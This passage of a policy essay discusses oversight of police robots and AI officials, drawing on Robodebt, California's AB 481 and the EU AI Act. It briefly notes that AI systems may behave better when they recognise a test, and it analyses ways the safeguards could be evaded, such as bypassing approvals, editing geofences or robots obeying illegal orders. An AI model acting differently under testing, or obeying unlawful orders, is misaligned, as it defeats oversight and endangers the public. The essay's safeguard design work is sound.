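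The two inquiries also differed over Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. The royal commission found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the legal advice had changed. The anti-corruption commission found no corrupt conduct. *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (Morrison, 2026) says that this cleared him of misleading Cabinet. A minister can fail in his duties without being corrupt, so the two findings do not entirely conflict, but the public still has no agreed answer about his responsibility.

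The responsibility gap that Matthias described cannot explain this outcome, because anyone could have predicted how the averaging would treat the income of someone who worked for half the year. Political theorists use the term "problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contribute to a decision that nobody seems responsible for the whole. A police force that buys, configures, deploys and supervises robots through different departments could have the same problem, even if engineers could explain everything the software did.

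### Whether strict liability would be enough

Under strict liability, the police agency would pay for any wrongful injury or detention by its robots, whether or not anyone was at fault. The man on the bench would need to show only that the robot had wrongly held and hurt him, not what the officer knew or who chose the settings. If the robot was defective, the city could recover the money from the manufacturer.

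Robodebt is good evidence for this approach. The claimants had a strong case for getting their money back, because the government had no right to keep it, whatever its officials had believed. By the time of the first settlement, for A$112 million, the government had refunded A$707.9 million. Claims for distress were much weaker, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia decision that approved the settlement. The judge doubted that the government owed the claimants a duty of care and saw little evidence that officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful.

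The royal commission then uncovered thousands of new documents. They supported a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. In June 2026 Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. He thought misfeasance was hard to prove against individual officials, but that the government's liability would have been easy to establish if they had committed it. Most eligible people can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 or A$1,000, depending on their circumstances. Those who want an individual assessment may wait until mid-2028 to be paid, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. They might have been paid years ago if the government had been strictly liable for the harm as well as the debt.

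Strict liability would do less to prevent a repeat. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but the scheme cost it more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). A loss like that should deter a treasury, but taxpayers bear it, and the officials who ran the scheme may have moved on before the government has to pay. If robots save a police force $5 million a year in wages and cost it $1 million in compensation, the force may keep paying. A charge that rises with each injury would help, as would taking the money from the police budget instead of the city's general funds.

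A legal settlement does not guarantee an explanation. The 2021 settlement over Australia's Robodebt scheme included no admission of liability, and the public learned how the scheme had come about only because a royal commission could compel officials to hand over documents. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek a review, and that departments publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them.

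People would also still want to find someone guilty. John Danaher, the philosopher who warned about algocracy, has described a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for harm a robot caused but nobody deserves punishment. Sometimes they should accept that nobody is to blame, as they might after a lightning strike. Otherwise, the officer with 20 robots is likely to be punished. But unlike lightning, a police robot has power over others because people decided to give it that power, and some of those people may have behaved badly. A payment from public funds should not protect anyone who did from punishment.

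In the Robodebt case, the clearest individual wrongs were lies to other officials and to the ombudsman. Investigators could prove these without deciding who was to blame for the whole scheme. The law could treat police robots the same way. If the chief read a report that the robot often misidentified people, hid it from the city council and kept the robot on patrol, a court could punish him for that. The city would pay for the broken wrist without waiting for the verdict.

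## The oversight that machine police and AI officials would need

Compensation comes after someone has been hurt, so oversight should prevent some of the harm. That means controlling the people who own the machines as well as finding faults in the machines, because police can misuse a robot that works perfectly. Each safeguard deals with only part of the problem, and most have already failed somewhere.

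### Approval by an elected body

The New York City Police Department acquired its K5 and Spot robots without asking the city council for permission or funding. It paid with money from civil forfeiture, in which police seize property they link to crime. Isaacs and colleagues argue that elected representatives should first decide whether police may have a robot, for what purposes and for how long.

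California has required something close to this since 2022. Under a law called AB 481, police need approval before they seek funds for, acquire or use "military equipment". The approval usually comes from the city council or, for a sheriff, the county's board of supervisors. The term includes unmanned, remotely piloted ground and air vehicles, even if they are donated or borrowed.

Under California's *Government Code Section 7070* and the sections after it, police must publish a proposed policy at least 30 days before a public hearing. The policy must describe what each machine can do, what police will use it for and what it will cost. The council may approve the policy only if it finds that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe, and that the policy will protect civil rights. Any purchase must be reasonably cost-effective, and police must have followed their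 previous policy or corrected any breaches. Every year the police report on how they used the equipment, and the council votes on whether to renew its approval. If a type of equipment no longer meets the standards, the council must withdraw approval for it or change the policy.

This prevents police from buying a machine before the public knows about it. Elected bodies do sometimes refuse. In Minneapolis, which is outside California, a proposal for a free 75-day drone trial failed on a 6 to 6 council vote in July 2026, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council votes down drone pilot program for police department* (2026). Residents had objected to more surveillance, and some council members had objected to the manufacturer's other customers. The refusal may have meant slower responses, since police in the precinct took a median of 7 minutes and 48 seconds to respond to calls and hoped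 that drones would be faster.

The main weakness of approval is that it covers only what the law describes. A robot that steers itself is arguably not "remotely piloted", so a police lawyer could claim that AB 481 doesn't apply to the most autonomous machines. The law also defines a type of equipment by its model number, which stays the same when a software update adds face recognition. Police would still need approval to use the robot for a new purpose, but they could say they were still using it for patrol. Isaacs and colleagues propose that lawmakers define robots narrowly, so that police need a new vote whenever a machine gains important abilities. A city could apply this to software by listing the permitted functions and treating any addition as a new machine.

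Some agencies face weaker rules or none. The California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 “Military Equipment” Use Policies* (2024) explains that state agencies, such as the California Highway Patrol, must publish a policy but don't have to get an elected body's approval or report each year. Sonoma County officials began using drones in 2019 to enforce local codes, such as building rules. American Civil Liberties Union investigators later found hundreds of warrantless searches over private property and no published policy, according to CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026). AB 481 probably did not cover the code inspectors, since it applies to police, sheriffs, prosecutors and probation departments. A lawsuit led the county to promise, in September 2026, to get a warrant or consent before such inspections.

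### How well police have followed California's law

In early 2026, John Lindsay-Poland and Jennifer Tu of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, checked the websites of all 58 California sheriffs and the 50 largest city police departments. They told the state's attorney general in *California law enforcement agency compliance with AB 481* (2026) that only seven sheriffs and 16 police departments, about one agency in five, had posted both a policy and every annual report since 2022. Some had never posted a report, and others deleted old reports when posting new ones, which makes it hard for residents to see whether use is growing.

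The review measured what the public could find online, which may be less than councils received. For example, it found no report on how Oceanside police had used their equipment, but in June the department told the council that its drones had made 1,933 flights in a year, according to The Coast News' *Oceanside police add two drones to military-grade inventory* (2026). Other evidence suggests that the problem is not limited to what is posted online. The Los Angeles City Controller's *Audit* found that the city's police failed to detail when, why and how they had used military equipment. In Santa Ana, a police commander admitted that the department had broken the law for two years. "We messed up," he told a community meeting of about 10 people, according to LAist's *Santa Ana police have been violating state military equipment law*.

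Oakland's police also had a small audience in June 2026 when they reported that drone deployments had risen from 145 to 170 in a year and said they wanted drones to respond to emergency calls (Khalid 2026, *OPD wants to expand drone use*). The department reported no complaints about its military equipment, which is mildly reassuring, although people can't complain about drones they don't notice.

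AB 481 sets no fine for a department that fails to report. The Policing Project's *Accountability*, part of its framework for police robots, would let people sue over harm caused by violations, or create an independent body with the power to remedy it. Either would give police a stronger reason to comply than a yearly vote by a council that may never have received the report.

New York City requires its police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology, but not to get the city council's approval. The department's ground robots used to share a policy with "situational awareness cameras". After the council tightened the law in 2025, the department wrote a separate policy for tactical robots such as Digidog, its robot dog, so residents no longer have to look for the robot rules in a camera policy (NYPD's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026)).

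### Testing and end dates

A council can't judge a robot from its vendor's marketing. The Policing Project wants an outside body to set minimum safety standards for robots that work near people, independent testers to check them, and vendors to supply data for any claim about safety or results. Isaacs and colleagues suggest giving people grounds to sue vendors over false claims, and they suggest that police robots may eventually need a government licence.

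Testing can catch a robot that runs into pedestrians or confuses faces. It is less reliable for showing whether a robot would obey an illegal order, since AI systems sometimes behave better when they recognise a test. Testers should still give such orders, because a robot that obeys one even when it suspects a test is clearly unfit, but passing should count for much less than failing.

A contract with an end date requires supporters to show that a machine is worth keeping. New York piloted the K5 robot in the Times Square subway station for half of 2023. Critics pointed out that the station already had cameras and that the robot rarely left its charging pad, according to Governing, and the city did not bring it back. If the contract had continued until someone cancelled it, the K5 might still be there. But renewal can become a formality, especially once a force has cut the officers who used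 to do the work.

### Limits built into the machines

All these rules depend on police choosing to obey them. In 2026, Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposed limits that would also restrict what the machines can physically do. The post is mainly about the US federal government, and its suggestions on force are about military weapons, but police could adopt most of them.

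Geofencing uses software to stop a machine from operating outside a permitted area. A city could keep patrol robots out of homes, places of worship and the council's grounds, and could limit their tasks in a similar way. Geofencing prevents gradual expansion, such as police buying a robot for a car park and sending it through a housing estate a year later, but anyone who can edit the map can remove the limit.

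The Policing Project would also have human operators decide where a robot patrols and how it interacts with the public, although the robot could avoid obstacles by itself. When someone talks with a police robot, a named officer should be at the other end. The Hangzhou robots, which answer questions with a language model, would break this rule. The rule seems too strict for someone asking for directions, but sensible for someone the police suspect of a crime.

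Forethought also suggests requiring several people to authorise grave actions, as banks do for large transfers. This would stop one angry or corrupt commander, as long as the others are independent. Three deputies whom the same chief can sack would add little protection. A judge, an officer and someone chosen by the council would be much harder to pressure, but reaching all three would take longer.

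A third proposal would cap the amount of autonomous force that one person can command, to address the danger that a ruler will need only a few loyal officers. A chief could still tell ten officers to send ten robots each, but any officer could refuse. The cap has to count everything a person can control, including machines borrowed from another force, or a commander could comply on paper while controlling more than the cap allows.

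Finally, Forethought wants to prevent one company from controlling every layer of a government AI project. For police robots, this suggests buying from more than one supplier, so that one firm's faulty update or secret loyalty can't affect the whole fleet. However, a second supplier can also help a ruler who gives illegal orders. Suppose every robot runs the same model, which has an 80 per cent chance of obeying such an order. If half the robots switch to an independent model with the same chance, the chance that the whole fleet obeys falls to 64 per cent (0.8²), but the chance that at least half of it obeys rises to 96 per cent (1 − 0.2²). Two suppliers therefore make the public safer only if half the fleet is too small to carry out the order. The suppliers must also use different underlying models, or both halves may fail in the same way.

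### Logs and outside reports

Overseers need to know what robots are doing once they are on the street. The Policing Project recommends that software automatically record operators' commands and that police disclose, for each deployment, the type of incident, how they used the robot, what data it collected and how the incident ended. Police would also normally announce in advance where patrol robots will go and why, partly because a robot at a protest or a place of worship could frighten people away.

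Forethought proposes keeping comprehensive logs of government AI use and giving them the legal status of federal records, which officials may not destroy at will. It also proposes software that automatically reports suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee, so that reporting wouldn't depend on the goodwill of the agency under suspicion. These measures could make machines easier to supervise than people, because AI systems can leave a written record of each step and other AI systems can search millions of such records.

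Logs prevent a force from denying what it did, but only help if someone reads them. An oversight body may soon ignore all alarms if it receives 500 false ones a day, or ignore a crucial one if the president's allies control it. Logs that record everything also capture a lot about innocent people, so reviewers should normally see only the commands and the reasons for them, and open the video when something looks wrong.

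### Appeals, whistleblowers and withdrawal

When a machine wrongly identifies a person, someone must be able to correct the mistake. AB 481 requires police to explain how people can complain about each type of equipment and how they will get a timely answer. That is weaker than an appeal, because the police answer complaints about themselves and don't have to change anything. A proper appeal would go to someone outside the unit that uses the robot, who could cancel a fine or release a person but couldn't undo an injury.

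Only insiders can see some abuses, such as a commander ordering a technician to edit the map. Forethought calls for stronger protection for whistleblowers in national security, including a right to speak to Congress. Cities could similarly protect officers and suppliers' staff who report abuses to the council. But whistleblowing becomes a weaker safeguard as robots replace people, because fewer insiders are left to report abuses.

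Someone has to be able to take the machines away if other oversight fails. The Policing Project would require vendors to be able to disable robots when police break the law or the terms of service. Isaacs and colleagues would also make companies vet police forces before selling to them. A vendor shutdown could stop misuse quickly, but it would give a company power over public safety, and a hacker could use the switch too. Vendors may also not know about the misuse, because government AI contracts often forbid them to keep any data, as Forethought points out. It would be better to let a court or the council order the shutdown and require the vendor to carry it out.

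### The European Union's other rules

The EU's AI Act makes some of these controls law, though mostly for identifying people. Apart from the rules on human oversight in Article 14, the most important are in Article 5, which bans certain uses. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text. Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits, but they may use it to support a human assessment of a suspect when objective facts already link that person to a crime.

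Article 5 also bans police from using AI to identify people in public places in real time by their faces or other physical features, with narrow exceptions. Where national law allows it and it is strictly necessary, police may search for missing people and certain victims, try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or look for suspects in listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start first if they request approval within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data. They may never make a decision that harms someone legally based on the match alone. Burglary isn't a listed offence, so the robot that mistook a man on a bench for a burglar could not lawfully have scanned faces in real time for that purpose in the EU.

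Article 26 also bars police from using high-risk software to identify people from recordings unless there is a link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. Police must document each use and report every year. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must state who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, who will oversee the system and how people can complain.

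The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The high-risk rules in Articles 14, 26 and 27 will not apply to police until December 2027, a delay that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mainly bought time. For police robots, the delay is a greater worry than the Act's demands, because forces can adopt new systems in the meantime without the assessment that would tell residents what to expect.

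The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for national security, whichever body uses it. The exclusion wouldn't cover an ordinary patrol robot, but a government could buy a separate fleet and label it as national security. And a robot that pushes people without identifying them may fall outside the high-risk rules.

### An order to clear a peaceful protest

Suppose a California city owns 100 patrol robots, which the council has approved for watching streets and finding missing people. Prosecutors are investigating the mayor for bribery. One Friday evening, 3,000 people gather peacefully in the square outside city hall to demand that the mayor resign, and the mayor orders the police to use the robots to clear it.

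The council never approved that use, so the order breaks AB 481. The proposed moratorium on robotic force would also forbid pushing people out. These rules give the police chief a clear reason to refuse, but a vaguer policy could remove it. The draft that San Francisco's police presented in October 2026 would allow drones for "public safety response", according to CalMatters. It bars police from tracking activities that the First Amendment protects, including peaceful protest, but a mayor could call the crowd a threat to public safety. Cities already face the question of what equipment belongs at a protest. Police in Carlsbad, California, deployed a unit with military equipment for two planned protests in 2025, according to The Coast News' *Carlsbad police report no complaints over military equipment use* (2026).

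Suppose the chief obeys. Robots that testers had required to follow the law might still refuse, unless the mayor persuaded them that the crowd was rioting. If the square is outside the robots' permitted area, they will stop at the edge of that area. The mayor then needs someone to change the map, and that change should require the same approvals as using force. A judge who has to approve it would probably ask for evidence of violence, and should see live video from the square because the mayor's office could pick a misleading clip or fake one.

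If the mayor gets around the judge, perhaps by having a technician bypass the approval, the cap on robots per officer still matters. With a limit of ten robots each, the mayor needs ten officers. If each independently has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, at least eight will obey about 68 per cent of the time. The cap alone is therefore a poor defence if 80 robots can clear the square. A limit of two robots each would require at least 40 willing officers, which would be much harder to arrange quietly.

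Meanwhile the system has alerted the state's attorney general that 100 robots have received an order outside their approved purpose. The alert won't protect anyone that evening if the robots can clear the square in 20 minutes and a lawyer takes an hour to read it. It may still deter the mayor, who knows that it was sent and that nobody in the city can delete it. An officer who refuses could also phone a council member at once, without fear of losing her job. A court order to disable the robots would probably take hours. The city could avoid that delay by making permission expire every ten minutes, so that the robots return to their base unless the judge renews it. Protesters then wouldn't have to find a judge on a Friday night to stop the robots, because the mayor would have to keep getting approval to use them.

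Injured protesters could appeal or sue, and the log would help them. At the next yearly review, the council would have to withdraw approval or change the policy.

These safeguards would only ensure that robots did not make it easier to clear the square illegally. The mayor could still send human officers. The safeguards could also slow a justified operation, for example if armed men attacked the crowd, so the city would need enough human officers to act while the robots waited.

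### An AI official that awards contracts

Most of these safeguards would also suit an AI official that awards public contracts, and some would work better there. A parliament could approve the system for certain kinds of contract, publish the scoring rules and set an end date. Testers could run it on old tenders, including some they know were rigged. A limit on contract value could serve a similar purpose to a geofence. The system might award contracts worth up to €100,000 on its own, while larger ones would need signatures from two officials in separate institutions.

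Officials could evade that limit by splitting a €1.2 million contract into 12 smaller ones. The limit should therefore cover everything that one company or one official's department receives in a year, just as a limit on force should count borrowed robots. A second supplier is also more useful here than on the street. Its system could score the same bids, and a person could examine any large disagreement. The government can refuse to sign until someone has resolved the disagreement, whereas on the street half a fleet could still clear a square.

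The biggest difference from the protest is time. EU law already makes public bodies wait at least ten days between announcing the winner of a larger contract and signing it, so that losing bidders can object. A log or an appeal can therefore prevent harm, whereas at the protest it could mostly only record the harm. Withdrawing the machine is also easier, provided officials still know how to score a bid. No safeguard on this list would catch a bidder who had frightened competitors away before the tender opened, so human investigators would still be essential.

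### Cost, delay and secrecy

Forethought admits that some of its rules could slow the adoption of AI, and it takes seriously the worry that a democracy could fall behind foreign rivals. It therefore prefers safeguards that barely reduce capability. The worry is reasonable for an army but weak for a city, because requiring patrol robots to get a judge's permission before pushing someone wouldn't expose the city to invasion.

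Checking robots' work can take fairly little staff time when they do little. Oceanside's drones made 1,816 operational flights in a year. An auditor who spent 15 minutes on each would need 454 hours, or roughly a quarter of a full-time job. Small towns might share an auditor. Checking the Hangzhou robots' 230,000 reminders would take far longer, so auditors would have to check a sample.

Delay is a stronger objection in emergencies. The EU's 24-hour rule is a good compromise for searches, because police can delete data they should not have collected. It would be a bad rule for force, because a court that refuses approval the next day can't undo an injury.

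Some people think openness helps criminals. At the Oceanside meeting, a resident named Mary Davis compared AB 481 to making police play poker with their cards facing out. Criminals could exploit details of live operations and weak spots, but they gain little from learning that the police own 16 drones. The Policing Project allows police to keep a patrol location secret if they document significant reasons. A court or committee should be able to see those reasons, and the public should see them later. Forethought concedes that in national security, outsiders may learn very little however hard they try.

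Critics of police robots worry that rules make the machines seem acceptable. Isaacs replies, in Governing, that without rules, police will use them with few limits. This argument is persuasive where police already have robots. A council whose police have none can still refuse them, and the procedure should treat refusal as a normal result.

### Capture and removal

Overseers can come to serve the people they oversee. CalMatters reports that the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen gave San Francisco's police $9.4 million for drones and surveillance. Flock Safety, which sells cameras and drones, has reportedly spent millions on lobbying. A council that would otherwise have to find the money itself may look less critically at a gift, though neither fact proves that anyone changed a vote. AB 481 helps a little by requiring approval before police accept donations. Overseers should also have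 their own budget and technical staff, and several institutions should appoint them.

A government that wants to abuse its robots will try to remove the safeguards first. Forethought notes that only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and that the government could rescind it at any time. A statute is harder to change, and limits built into the hardware are harder still. But rulers can repeal a law if they control the legislature, or order new hardware if they control the supplier.

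Several safeguards protect the public much better than one only if they fail independently. Four independent safeguards that each have a 30 per cent chance of failing will all fail together 0.81 per cent of the time (0.3⁴). If one person can sack everyone who runs them, they may all fail together about as often as one does, so the approvals, the logs and the off switch should be under separate control.

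The size of the fleet is harder to change overnight than the rules for using it. A mayor who repealed every rule still couldn't control a city of a million people with 100 robots, and would need human officers, who might refuse. A city with 10,000 robots and 50 officers would lack that protection, whatever its laws. Councils should therefore limit the number of robots as well as their uses, and keep enough human officers to police the city without them.
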